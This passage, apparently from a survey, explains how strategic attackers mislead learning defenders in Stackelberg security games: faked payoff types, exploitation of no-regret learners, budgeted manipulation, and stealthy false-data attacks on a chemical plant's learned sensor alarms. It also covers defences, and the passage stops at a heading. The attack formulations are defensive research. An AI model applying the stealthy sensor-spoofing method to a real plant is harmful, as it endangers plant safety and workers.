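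Gan and colleagues also prove a stronger version for cases where the maximin strategy is fully mixed, meaning that it covers every target with a probability above 0 and below 1. Every optimal lie then leads to the maximin schedule, and claiming payoffs exactly opposite to the defender's, which makes the game zero-sum, is always an optimal lie. They consider the condition mild, since defenders seldom leave a target unguarded and seldom have enough guards to cover one all the time. Under this condition, background knowledge about the attacker doesn't prevent the lie unless it rules out the zero-sum type, which is a very natural type to suspect in a security problem.

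The defender could have computed its maximin strategy before seeing any attacks. In the fully mixed case, this strategy gives the defender the same payoff wherever the attack falls, so a misled defender gets exactly the payoff it would have had without learning. Knowing the attacker's true type would have reduced the defender's loss by 1/4 per attack. If the defender plays the learned schedule unchanged, an attacker who controls the record of past attacks can remove that entire reduction by misrepresenting its type.

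### Committing to a policy

The lie works because the defender always plays the best schedule against the type it has learned. Suppose the defender instead announces that, if the attacker seems to value A and B equally, it will cover A with probability 0.50 and B with probability 0.49, leaving the guard idle 1 per cent of the time. An attacker of that type would strictly prefer B, so an attacker imitating that type must attack B too. The attack succeeds 51 per cent of the time and B is worth only 1, so lying yields 0.51, less than the 0.75 from honesty. If the attacker really does value the targets equally, this schedule raises the defender's average loss only from 0.50 to 0.51.

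Gan and colleagues call a rule of this kind a policy. For each attacker type the defender might learn, the policy specifies a schedule and a target, and the target must be that type's best response to the schedule. The attacker knows the policy, from an announcement or long experience, and imitates whichever type gives it the highest payoff.

A policy has to take account of every type the attacker might imitate, as some variations on the guard example show.

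| Policy | Value of A the attacker acts on | Coverage of A and B | Target hit | Defender's loss | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play the learned optimum | 3 (true) | 0.75, 0.25 | A | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Play the learned optimum | 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | A | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Cut B by 0.01 only if A seems worth 1 | 1 | 0.50, 0.49 | B | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Cut B by 0.01 only if A seems worth 1 | 1.01 | 0.502, 0.498 | A | 0.50 | 1.49 |
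| Always cut B by 0.01 | 3 (true) | 0.75, 0.24 | B | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Always cut B by 0.01 | 99 | 0.99, 0.00 | B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The narrow exception solves the problem if the only possible values of A are 3 and 1. If the attacker can also act as if A were worth 1.01, it avoids the exception and gains almost as much as before. Gan and colleagues mention, as a first step, cutting the coverage of B regardless of what the defender learns. This stops the attacker from imitating the zero-sum type, but it also makes an honest attacker switch from A to B, which has little cover, and it rewards an attacker who exaggerates the value of A until the guard abandons B.

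Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) show in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* that a defender who distrusts its observations can waste useful information by ignoring them and playing one schedule against everybody. In their example, a ranger patrols one of two areas, and black-market prices make the poacher one of two types with equal probability. One type is keener on the first area and can raise its average payoff from 0 to 1 by imitating the other. The best single schedule gives the ranger an average payoff of 0. A policy with a separate schedule for each type gives 0.2475, because it steers the imitated type towards the second area, where the imitator would lose 1/3 on average. They also show that deception can occasionally help the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who pretends to like cooperation more than it does reassures the leader enough for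 it to cooperate, and both end up better off.

### Finding the best policy

The defender needs a score to compare policies. The payoff against the worst attacker type can't be used to tell a good policy from a naive one, because no policy can score higher than the naive policy of playing the learned optimum. Gan and colleagues prove that no policy gets more than the maximin payoff from an attacker whose interests really are the opposite of the defender's. The naive policy already gets at least that much from every type.

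They therefore compare each policy with what the defender could have achieved. For each attacker type, they divide the defender's payoff when the attacker lies as well as it can by the payoff the defender would have had from an honest attacker of the same type. The lowest of these ratios is the policy's efficiency, which lies between 0 and 1 if all payoffs are first shifted so that none is negative. In the guard example, adding 1 to the defender's payoffs turns the losses of 1/4 and 1/2 into payoffs of 3/4 and 1/2, so the naive policy scores 2/3 against the true type. Adding 2 instead would give 6/7, so efficiency is better for comparing policies within one game than for judging how serious manipulation is.

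When there is a finite list of possible types, Gan and colleagues can find the most efficient policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the numbers of guards, targets and types. The algorithm picks a score to aim for, say 0.9, and sorts the types from the one that gives the defender most under honesty to the one that gives least. Working down the list, it calculates two requirements for the coverage of each target:

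- If this type hits the target, the defender must get at least 0.9 of its honest payoff.
- No type higher on the list may gain by imitating this one.

The algorithm lets the type pick its favourite target at the lowest coverage that meets both requirements, and adds that target to the policy. Other targets never get more coverage than they had in the honest schedule. If the finished policy reaches the score, the algorithm tries a higher one. If it falls short, the proof guarantees that no other policy could have reached that score, so the algorithm tries a lower one. Under the policy it finds, every type does best by behaving honestly.

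In the guard example, if A can only have the value 3 or 1, the algorithm can aim for a perfect score of 1. It handles the type with the value 3 first and keeps that type's honest schedule, which covers A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. To stop this type from imitating the other one, the other type's schedule would need coverage of 3/4 on A but only 1/2 on B. With that coverage, an attacker who values the targets equally prefers B, so the policy covers each target with probability 1/2 and directs this type to B. The defender makes B the better choice by cutting its coverage slightly, for example to 0.49. Control over the attack record then adds almost nothing to the defender's loss, so the compromise value of a data source depends heavily on how the defender uses the data.

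The algorithm relies on the special structure of security games. Gan and colleagues prove that finding the most efficient policy is NP-hard for Stackelberg games in general, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

When the list of types is infinite or unknown, the defender can use a rule of thumb based on quantal response, a model of imperfectly rational players who choose better options more often but not always. The defender starts with the schedule that is optimal against the learned type, which usually leaves that type indifferent between several targets. It then picks one of these targets at random, favouring those where an attack would hurt the defender less, and cuts coverage there slightly to draw the attacker to it. An honest attacker is indifferent to which target is picked, but one that lies about its type can no longer count on getting the target it wants.

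This may not be enough to make lying unprofitable. In the guard example, if A seems to be worth 1, an attack on A and an attack on B are equally bad for the defender, so the rule picks each half the time. The liar gains 3/2 in one case and 1/2 in the other, for an average of 1, which is more than the 3/4 it would get by being honest.

Gan and colleagues tested the policies on randomly generated games, typically with 50 targets, 10 guards and 100 attacker types, and averaged each result over at least 50 runs. With purely random types, the naive policy, which ignores manipulation, reduced the defender's payoff very little. When they added the zero-sum type to every list, the naive policy did much worse, while the optimal policy sometimes came close to the full payoff the defender would get against an honest attacker. The quantal response rule usually fell between the two. A random list seldom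 contains a type worth imitating, so the danger depends mainly on whether the defender would believe that the attacker's payoffs are the exact opposite of its own.

The optimal policy is practical to compute. It took 3.5 seconds on an ordinary computer for 1,000 types and 100 targets, and about eight minutes for 5,000 types and 500 targets. These times exclude finding the honest schedules. The quantal response rule took 0.2 seconds on the larger problem. All the tests used finite lists of types, because Gan and colleagues did not know how to compute the attacker's best lie against the rule of thumb when the list is infinite.

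### Lies in other Stackelberg games

Outside security games, the follower may have even more freedom. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, let the follower imitate any payoffs. They prove that the follower can induce exactly those outcomes that give the leader at least its maximin payoff. The follower can find the outcome it prefers among these by solving one linear program for each of its actions, then construct the false payoffs in polynomial time.

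The follower's lie works like a threat. If the leader makes the commitment the follower wants, the follower plays its chosen response. It responds to any commitment the leader might prefer in a way that makes that commitment unattractive to the leader. A suspicious leader could check whether all these responses fit a single set of payoffs, since arbitrary threats might not. Birmpas and colleagues show that this check wouldn't help, because the follower can reach every outcome that arbitrary threats could achieve using responses that fit a single set of payoffs.

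One of their examples shows how much a follower can gain by acting as if its payoffs were different. The leader gets 1 if it plays Up and the follower plays Left, and otherwise nothing. The follower gets a fixed amount, say 0.1, from playing Right. If it plays Left, it gets 1 when the leader plays Down and nothing when the leader plays Up. An honest follower plays Left as long as the leader plays Down at least 10 per cent of the time, so the leader plays Up with probability 0.9 and the follower averages 0.1. If the follower acts as if Right were worth 0.99, it plays Left only if the leader plays Down at least 99 per cent of the time. The follower's average then rises to 0.99, and the leader's falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

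The follower could gain slightly more by claiming that Right was worth exactly 1, but then all commitments would be equally good for the leader, and it would have no reason to pick the one the follower wants. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can always get as close as it likes to the best outcome while leaving the leader only one optimal choice, except in games where the leader's payoffs contain certain exact ties.

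These results assume that the follower knows the leader's payoffs. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. The follower pretends to have different payoffs in each round, observes which commitment the leader chooses in response, and finds the best payoffs to fake after a polynomial number of such experiments. A defender that readily recalculates its schedule therefore gains little protection from keeping its priorities secret. Birmpas and colleagues leave countermeasures as an open question, and expect the best policy to be very hard to compute when the follower can imitate any payoffs.

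### How long the attacker keeps up the lie

Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps behaving like the false type after the defender has settled on a schedule. This assumption hardly matters against a naive defender, because the maximin schedule lets the attacker hit the target it really prefers while still acting like the false type. The assumption matters much more for the remedy. Coverage of 0.50 and 0.49 makes the lie unprofitable only if the liar then hits B. A liar who stops pretending and hits A gains 3/2 on average, as if the defender had no policy.

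Gan and colleagues set this possibility aside because such a switch would reveal the manipulation and complicate the game. That is reasonable for a poacher who returns every week, since the ranger can change the patrols after the first attack that doesn't fit the earlier pattern, but much less so for an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

*Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, by Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, makes the opposite assumption, that the attacker lies only while the defender is learning and then chooses its best target. The defender knows the payoffs but not how carefully the attackers as a group choose their targets. It estimates this from a record in which one clever attacker has mixed misleading attacks with those of ordinary attackers. The defender then calculates the whole range of true behaviour that could have produced the misleading estimate, and chooses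 the schedule with the best guaranteed result over that range, assuming that the clever attacker will stop pretending. In simulations on more than 200 random games per data point, this defender did much better than one who trusted the record, and the clever attacker gained much less. The method needs to know what share of the attacks came from the clever attacker, which would be hard for a ranger to judge from old snares.

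An attacker may not find it worthwhile to mislead the defender if it discounts future gains. Haghtalab and colleagues suppose that the attacker values a gain in the next round slightly less than the same gain now, because it is impatient or may not be around to enjoy it. If the defender waits before acting on any observation, a false answer lowers the attacker's payoff immediately and benefits it only after the delay. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a discount of 10 per cent a round, their formula gives a delay of 70 rounds to ensure that the attacker never gives up more than 0.01 in any round to mislead the defender. Clinch can learn from answers this close to honest. With a discount of 1 per cent, the delay grows to 922 rounds.

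Waiting therefore suits a defender who faces many small attacks, such as fare dodging or spam, but is of little use against rare and serious ones. It also gives no protection against a perfectly patient attacker, the kind Gan and colleagues assume, who cares only about the schedule the defender eventually adopts. Continuing to learn indefinitely does not help either. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) shows that a follower with a fixed false pattern of responses can also mislead a leader who never stops learning. A follower facing such a leader is also free to change the pattern from round to round.

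## Defenders who keep learning over many rounds

Some defenders keep updating their defence, such as a ranger who replans the patrol every week or a spam filter that retrains every night. Each update depends on what the attacker has done so far, so an attacker who knows the update rule can plan a series of moves around it. A defender who updates faster than the attacker can adapt becomes the follower in the game. The benchmark is the attacker's Stackelberg value, V, which is the average payoff the attacker would get by committing to its best mixed strategy while the defender best responds. An attacker who averages more than V is profiting from the way the defender learns, because a defender who knew the attacker's strategy would have limited the attacker to V.

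### Regret and swap regret

Theorists usually judge a learning rule by its regret, which compares the defender's total payoff with what the best single action would have earned over the same rounds. If the defender plays action aₜ in round t, and uₜ(a) is the payoff that action a would have earned in that round, then over T rounds

regret = max over a of Σ uₜ(a) − Σ uₜ(aₜ).

Swap regret is stricter. It compares the defender's total with what it would have earned by consistently replacing some of its actions with others, for example by guarding the west gate every time it had chosen the east gate. If f is a rule that names a replacement for each action (possibly the same action), then

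swap regret = max over f of Σ [uₜ(f(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)].

Suppose a guard watches one of three gates each night for 12 nights, and catches the thief if they are at the same gate.

| Gate the guard watched | Nights | Thief at north | Thief at east | Thief at west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| East | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The guard catches the thief on six nights. Watching the west gate every night would also have caught the thief six times, and watching either of the other gates every night would have done so fewer times, so the guard's regret is zero. But on the nights when the guard chose the east gate, watching the west gate would have caught the thief four times instead of twice, so the swap regret is 2.

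Both measures assume the thief's visits would be the same whatever the guard did. A thief who learned that the guard was always at the west gate would go elsewhere, so low regret doesn't prove that the guard did well against an opponent who reacts.

A learning rule has vanishing regret if its average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does. Always choosing the action with the best record so far does not guarantee this. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives an example with two actions in which this rule earns nothing in every round, although sticking to either action would have earned about half the maximum. An opponent can exploit any rule with predictable choices in the same way, so the defender has to randomise. A standard method, exponential weights, gives each action a probability that grows exponentially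 with its past total payoff. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its average regret after T rounds is at most 2√(ln k / T), which is about 0.04 for 50 actions and 10,000 rounds.

To make swap regret vanish as well, the defender can run one copy of such a rule for each action. Each copy recommends odds for the next move and weights each round by the probability that the defender played that copy's action. The defender then sets its own odds so that the chance of consulting each copy equals the chance of playing that copy's action. This method is somewhat slower, and the best bound Hartline reports for it is 2√(k ln k / T), or about 0.28 for the same 50 actions and 10,000 rounds.

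*Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026) applies random perturbation to patrols. In each round, an attacker from a known list of types hits its favourite target, which reveals its type to the defender. The defender counts how often each type has appeared, adds random noise to the counts, and computes the best patrol for the noisy counts. Its total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T. Without the noise, regret grew in proportion to T on a sequence designed to deceive the defender. The calculation took roughly ten minutes for 45 targets and 45 types. The guarantee covers only ordinary regret, which can vanish while an attacker with aims of its own still does better than V.

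### Exploiting the defender's memory

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a player who plans ahead against one who learns. It shows that the planner can get nearly V or more per round against any learner with vanishing regret, provided each of the learner's actions is sometimes better than its alternatives. The planner plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the best one, and the learner gradually discovers that response.

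Sometimes the planner can do much better by changing its behaviour halfway through. Deng and colleagues prove this with a small game. In the version shown here, the attacker is the planner and chooses a row, while the defender is the learner and chooses a column. Each cell lists the attacker's payoff first. In place of the 0.1, the original game uses a small number that shrinks as the game gets longer.

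| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The attacker wants to play Bottom against Right, which gives it 2. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the defender prefers Middle and the attacker gets −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0 on average, so V is 0.

Now suppose the attacker and defender play 1,000 rounds, and the defender always picks the column with the highest total so far. The attacker plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

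| Rounds | Attacker | Defender | Attacker's payoff | Running totals for Left, Middle, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | −450, 0, 0 |

In the first phase, the defender learns that Left is slightly good and Middle is terrible. After the attacker switches, Left loses its small lead in just 50 rounds, and the defender moves to Right. Middle is now the best response, but its total is so low after 500 bad rounds that it only catches up with Right's as the game ends. The attacker averages 0.9 per round, although V is 0. With smaller values in place of 0.1 and more rounds, the average approaches 1.

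The defender in this example always plays the action with the best past total, but randomising as exponential weights does would not protect it. Deng and colleagues prove the result for every "mean-based" rule, meaning one that seldom plays an action whose past total is far behind the best. Exponential weights and several other popular rules are mean-based. They move from one column to the next more gradually than this defender, but the effect on the attacker's total is negligible in a long game.

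The defender's regret in this run is zero, because it earned 0 in total and no single column played in every round would have earned more. Its swap regret is 450, because playing Middle in the 450 rounds when it played Right would have earned 1 each time.

The attacker's extra payoff isn't a direct loss to the defender, whose total of 0 is also what it would have got by answering an even mix of Top and Bottom with Right. The defender did miss the chance to gain 450 by noticing the switch. Deng and colleagues prove that no attacker can average noticeably more than V against a learner with vanishing regret if the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same amount. The exploit therefore needs interests that are only partly opposed, and an analyst has to check separately how much the defender loses from it.

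It also requires a defender with at least three actions. With two, a swap can only replace the first action with the second, replace the second with the first, or exchange them. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two swaps, so vanishing regret implies vanishing swap regret.

### Why low swap regret protects the defender

A defender with low swap regret judges each action only by the rounds in which it played that action. When it switches from Left to Right in round 551, it starts a fresh record for Right, and Middle is ahead in that record from the first round. The defender soon moves to Middle, so the attacker gets −2 instead of 2.

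The general proof by Deng and colleagues uses the same idea. It groups the rounds by the defender's action and treats the frequencies of the attacker's moves within each group as a mixed strategy. If swap regret is low, the defender's action in each group must be close to a best response to that mixed strategy. V is by definition the most the attacker can average when the defender best responds, so the attacker averages little more than V in any large group, and little more than V overall.

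*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse. If a learning rule does not have vanishing swap regret, there is some game in which an opponent can beat V by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. That game may be very different from the one a particular defender faces, so a defender who knows the payoffs might still be safe with a simpler rule.

The protection can take many rounds to take effect. Hartline gives a game in which the attacker earns 1 if it plays Up and the defender plays Left, the defender earns a small amount, say 0.01, if it plays Right against Up, and all other payoffs are 0. A fully informed defender would play Right whenever there was any chance of Up, so V is 0. But a defender with an average swap regret of only 0.005 might play Left while the attacker plays Up half the time, which gives the attacker 0.5 a round. When a mistake barely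 lowers the defender's payoff but greatly raises the attacker's, the defender's regret has to become tiny before it offers much protection.

The theorem also applies only to finite games of complete information. Hartline notes that the defender must meet stronger conditions than vanishing swap regret in Bayesian games, where players have private information, and in games with several moves per round.

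### Misleading a patrol planner step by step

Patrol planners often fit a statistical model of the attackers instead of using a rule with a regret guarantee. *Behavioral Learning in Security Games* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2023) simulates a defender who does this repeatedly, as some wildlife rangers do. At each step, the defender uses the entire record of patrols and attacks to fit a model of how attackers choose targets, then computes the best patrol against that model. The attacker sees the patrol and distributes up to 50 attacks among the targets. It is perfectly rational but may pretend to make mistakes, accepting a lower payoff now to distort the next patrol.

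The attacker plans its attacks across all the steps to maximize its total payoff. This is hard because an attack at one step affects every later model and patrol. Nguyen and Sinha compute how a small change in each attack would carry through the defender's calculations, and use this to improve the plan gradually from several starting points. The method finds good plans but not necessarily the best one, so an attacker with a better plan might gain more than they report.

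The experiments used 60 random games of four or eight steps, in which the players' payoffs ranged from unrelated to exactly opposed. The defender used one of three behaviour models: quantal response; SUQR, a version that weighs several features of each target; or SHARP, a more complex model that also allows for distorted perceptions of probability. The attacker planned against one of these models, which was not always the one the defender used.

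With 12 targets, four steps and an attacker who planned against quantal response, the attacker's average payoff per step was:

| Defender's actual model | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|
| Quantal response | 1.03 |
| SUQR | 0.41 |
| SHARP | 0.20 |
| None (both sides play the Stackelberg equilibrium) | 0.03 |

Keeping the model secret therefore removed much of the attacker's gain but not all of it. In one combination, where the attacker planned against SHARP but the defender used quantal response, the attacker did worse in the 12-target games than without manipulation. The defender lost substantially whether or not the attacker guessed the model correctly. An earlier version of the paper, *The Art of Manipulation* (2022), also includes games in which the defender could protect only 30 per cent of the targets instead of 50 per cent, and manipulation gained the attacker less in those games.

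The attacker's payoff per step was lower in the eight-step games than in the four-step ones. Nguyen and Sinha explain that the attacker keeps giving up payoff to maintain the pretence, while each new attack has less effect on a growing record.

The comparison with 0.03 probably overstates the effect of deception alone. In that baseline, the defender correctly treats the attacker as perfectly rational. In the other cases, it fits a model of an attacker who makes mistakes, which would be wrong even without deception, so some of the gap may come from the choice of model. Separating the two effects would require a test in which the defender fits the same models to an attacker who hits its best target at every step, without trying to deceive.

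### A budget for manipulation

An attacker can usually mislead the defender only to a limited extent. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study how the damage depends on the amount of manipulation. In their model, a leader sets an incentive, such as a tax or an insurance term, that depends on the follower's action. The best incentive also depends on the follower's type, a single number that only the follower knows. Each round, the leader sees the follower's action with some random noise, updates its estimate of the type, and adjusts the incentive.

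The follower wants the leader to believe that its type is a different number. To mislead the leader, it can shift its action away from its best immediate response, at a cost proportional to the square of the shift. The manipulation budget C caps the expected total of these costs over all T rounds. The leader's regret here is its extra cost compared with a leader who knew the type from the start, rather than with the best single action in hindsight.

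Güçlü and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the best achievable regret grows in the order of

max{log T, min{C, T}}.

The logarithm comes from the noise. Even if the follower is honest, the leader's squared error after t observations is around 1/t, and these errors add up to about log T. The C comes from imitation. Leaving out constants, a follower with a budget of C = 100 over T = 10,000 rounds can shift every action by 0.1, because 0.1² × 10,000 = 100. It can then produce exactly the observations that a slightly different type would. The leader can't tell the two types apart, so its estimate can stay wrong by about 0.1 in every round, and the squared errors also add up to 100. Regret cannot grow faster than T, even with a larger budget. The leader keeps its estimate within a known range of types, which limits what the follower can gain by misleading it, so even a roughly rational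 follower would not use more than order T of its budget on manipulation.

| Budget C over 10,000 rounds | Order of the leader's regret | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

The formula omits game-dependent constants, so these figures show how regret grows but do not predict actual losses. If the record of observations is a component that the attacker may or may not control, its compromise value in this game is of order C once C is well above log T.

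No method of estimating the type from past observations can beat the lower limit, and a simple one already reaches it. The leader corrects each observation for the effect of its own incentive, averages the results, and keeps the estimate within the known range of types. The leader doesn't need to know C to do this. The proof covers one family of games with quadratic costs and a fixed form of incentive. A leader who could redesign the incentive might do better.

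A little manipulation can even help the leader. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which the leader uses only the latest observation and, by design, underestimates the type. Its estimate averages 0.462 when the true value is 1. The follower wants the leader to believe the value is 3, so it pushes the estimate up, which also brings it closer to the true value. With a budget of 0.0003 per round, the average estimate rises to about 0.476. By their formula, the leader's average regret falls from 0.1461 to 0.1457. With a budget of 0.01 per round, the regret rises to 0.1546, because the shifts in the follower's action also harm the leader directly.

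The benefit is less than 0.3 per cent, and 0.0003 is close to the best possible budget for the leader in this example. The leader would gain far more by correcting the bias, which the simple averaging method does. In a version of the game with different costs, manipulation hurt the leader from the start.

### When learning still pays

These results could suggest that a defender shouldn't try to learn from a patient opponent at all. Economists have a well-known result like this for pricing. If a seller meets the same buyer every day and the buyer's valuation of the product never changes, a patient buyer will turn down a fair price today if that leads to lower prices later. The seller can then do no better than to choose the best single price based on its prior beliefs and charge it every day.

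Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* that pricing is an exception. They generate Stackelberg games at random, with a follower who knows its own type, plans ahead and values the future as much as the leader does. The leader commits in advance to a policy for reacting to each history of play. They prove that, under a condition on how the payoffs are drawn, the probability that the leader can gain from learning approaches one as the number of possible follower types grows. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, but in their simulations the leader did nearly as well with a simpler approach of learning only during the first few rounds and then using what it had learned.

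The two kinds of result are compatible because they compare a learning leader with different standards. Albert and colleagues ask whether a leader who learns can beat one who repeats a single strategy, while Güçlü and colleagues measure how far a learning leader falls short of one who knows everything. A defender can therefore gain from learning and still do much worse than one with full knowledge.

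They also differ in what they average over. Albert and colleagues assume that the leader knows how likely each type is and wants the best average payoff. They note that in related work where the leader prepares for the worst case, a fixed strategy is already optimal, much as a naive defender in the guard game could count on no more than the maximin schedule. Random games are also easier for the defender than many real ones, as in the tests by Gan and colleagues, where manipulation did much harm only when the attacker could pose as the defender's exact opposite. A defender should therefore be cautious about relying on the average-case result if its opponents might want whatever hurts it most.

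### Hardening the learning rule

Delaying updates discourages an impatient attacker from lying but increases regret. The simplest way to add a delay of D rounds is to run D separate copies of the learning algorithm in turn, but this can multiply the regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues do better in security games by collecting the attacker's responses in batches. For n targets, their regret is of order n(log T + 1/(1 − γ)), ignoring smaller factors, where 1 − γ is the attacker's discount per round. With 10 targets, 10,000 rounds and γ = 0.99, the first term is about 92 and the second is 1,000, so the attacker's patience accounts for most of the bound. If the defender doesn't know γ, a version that tries several delays at once still works but has higher regret.

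A patient attacker can wait out the delay. In the game of Deng and colleagues, the defender would react a little later to the switch from Top to Bottom, and in a long game the attacker would gain about as much as without the delay. Delay also slows the defender's reaction to real changes, such as a new gang of poachers.

A rule with vanishing swap regret works against patient attackers, but it learns more slowly when there are many actions. The defender is still the follower, because the rule only limits the attacker to what the attacker could get by leading. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025), the defender leads by choosing the learning rule itself. The defender knows the possible types of opponent and how likely each one is. It announces a rule, and the opponent then plays the sequence of moves that suits it best.

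If the defender requires vanishing regret, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues can find the best rule in polynomial time. Under this rule, the defender in effect offers each type of opponent a pattern of joint play, and switches to a rule with vanishing swap regret if the opponent departs from the pattern. Without the regret requirement, their method can take exponential time when both the game and the list of types are large. The efficient version depends on having the right list of types, which defenders often lack. They also cite earlier work showing that in some games exponential weights is "Pareto-dominated", meaning that another rule does at least as well against every opponent and better against some.

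A third approach is to limit how much any one party can influence what the defender learns. Under the budget result, if the defender could cut C from 10,000 to 100 over 10,000 rounds, the order of its regret would fall by a factor of 100. But Güçlü and colleagues assume the budget without explaining how to enforce it. Haghtalab and colleagues mention one technique used in auctions, differential privacy, which adds noise to a calculation so that no single participant's data can change the result by much.

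Limiting the weight of each source suits a spam filter that learns from a million users better than a ranger who faces one gang. The filter can still learn from its other accounts, though an attacker with many accounts can get around the limit. If one gang sets nearly all the snares in a park, a ranger who discounts that gang's behaviour has little left to learn from. Tighter limits also stop helping beyond a certain point. Over 10,000 rounds, noise alone causes regret on the order of 9, so reducing a budget of 5 to zero would make little difference.

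## Learned alarms on a chemical plant's sensors

In the games so far, attackers could mislead a learning defender only by changing their own behaviour. An attacker who takes over sensors can also feed the defender false readings. False readings are especially dangerous in a chemical plant, where automatic controllers act on them. If a false reading makes a hot reactor look cold, the controller heats the reactor further.

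In *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos studied alarms that learn how a plant's sensors normally relate to each other. In their model, the defender sets each alarm's sensitivity, and the attacker then takes over some of the sensors.

### Predicting one sensor from the others

The defender first records the plant running normally, then trains a regression model for each sensor it wants to check. The model predicts what that sensor should read, given what the other sensors read at the same moment. If zₛ is the reading from sensor s and fₛ(z₋ₛ) is the prediction from the other sensors, the alarm sounds when

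|zₛ − fₛ(z₋ₛ)| > τₛ,

where τₛ is the threshold for that sensor.

Suppose two feed pipes carry 30 and 20 litres a second into a main pipe, and each of the three pipes has a meter. The model learns that the first feed equals the main flow minus the second feed, so it predicts 50 − 20 = 30 for the first meter. If the alarm goes off when the reading differs from the prediction by more than 2, a reading of 25 sets it off but a reading of 28 does not. An attacker who controls only the first meter can therefore hide a shift of up to 2 litres a second. An attacker who also controls the main meter can hide a much larger shift by changing both readings equally, because the first reading then still matches its prediction.

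A threshold of zero would catch the smaller shift too, but real readings contain noise, so the alarm would sound constantly.

### The attacker's problem

Ghafouri and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the plant, the predictions and the thresholds, and can make up to B sensors report false values. It wants to shift one safety-relevant reading as far as possible without setting off an alarm. If yₛ is what sensor s would honestly report, an attacker who wants sensor k to read low has to

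minimise zₖ, subject to |zₛ − fₛ(z₋ₛ)| ≤ τₛ for every sensor with an alarm, and zₛ ≠ yₛ for at most B sensors.

The model can also limit how far each reading may move. The attacker solves the problem for every safety-relevant sensor and picks the one with the largest shift.

The attacker can't choose its sensors one at a time, because a false reading that hides a change in one sensor is also used to predict other sensors' readings and may set off their alarms. If the attacker can falsify 10 of the 41 sensors, there are more than 1.1 billion sets to choose from.

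Ghafouri and colleagues prove that finding the worst attack is NP-hard by relating it to the independent set problem, which asks for k points in a network with no direct link between any two of them. For any network, they construct an imaginary plant with one sensor for each point and one more for the attacker to shift. The attacker can shift that sensor's reading by a certain amount without setting off an alarm only if the network contains such a set of points. A fast method for finding the worst attack on any plant would therefore also solve the independent set problem quickly for any network, which no known method can do.

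This result gives a real plant little protection, because the proof concerns the hardest cases and uses hypothetical alarms unlike those a plant would use. If the predictions are linear, the attacker's problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a kind of problem planners also solve to find the worst attack on a power grid. For neural networks, Ghafouri and colleagues used a search that improves an attack in small steps and so may miss the worst one.

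### Setting the thresholds

The defender moves first by committing to a threshold for each alarm. Lower thresholds leave less room for hidden shifts but cause more false alarms. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) reports that other researchers had already pointed out this trade-off, and that an earlier Stackelberg game also penalised the defender for switching between thresholds. In the 2018 version, the defender minimises the largest hidden shift, summed over a test period, while keeping the total number of false alarms close to a chosen baseline.

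The algorithm moves false alarms from one sensor to another:

1. Start with thresholds that give an acceptable number of false alarms, ignoring attacks.
2. Calculate the worst undetected shift for each safety-relevant sensor.
3. Lower the threshold slightly where the shift is largest, and count the extra false alarms.
4. Raise the threshold where the shift is smallest, until that alarm gives the same number fewer.
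5. Calculate the attacks again, and keep the new thresholds if the largest shift has not grown.
6. Repeat until no further step helps or the algorithm reaches a set number of rounds.

Suppose a plant has two sensors, and an attacker can hide a shift of five times the threshold on sensor A but only a shift equal to the threshold on sensor B.

| Round | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Worst shift on A | Worst shift on B | False alarms a day (A + B) |
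|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 12 + 12 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 14 + 10 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 17 + 7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 20 + 4 |

The worst shift falls from 5 to 3.5 and the total stays at 24 false alarms a day. If another step raised A's false alarms to 24, the defender would have to turn B's alarm off to keep the same total. Sensor B would then become the attacker's best target, so the algorithm would reject that step.

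This method may not find the best thresholds. Athanasopoulos, Laverty and colleagues (2026) solve a related game exactly in *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games*. The defender chooses a region in which the system should stay, and the attacker then chooses from a range of possible disturbances. The defender's payoff is the margin by which the controller can keep the system inside the region. They show that only a finite number of extreme attacks matter, which reduces the game to a finite set of linear programs. But their result applies only to linear systems with bounded disturbances, and the defender chooses a safe region instead of alarm thresholds.

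### The Tennessee-Eastman experiment

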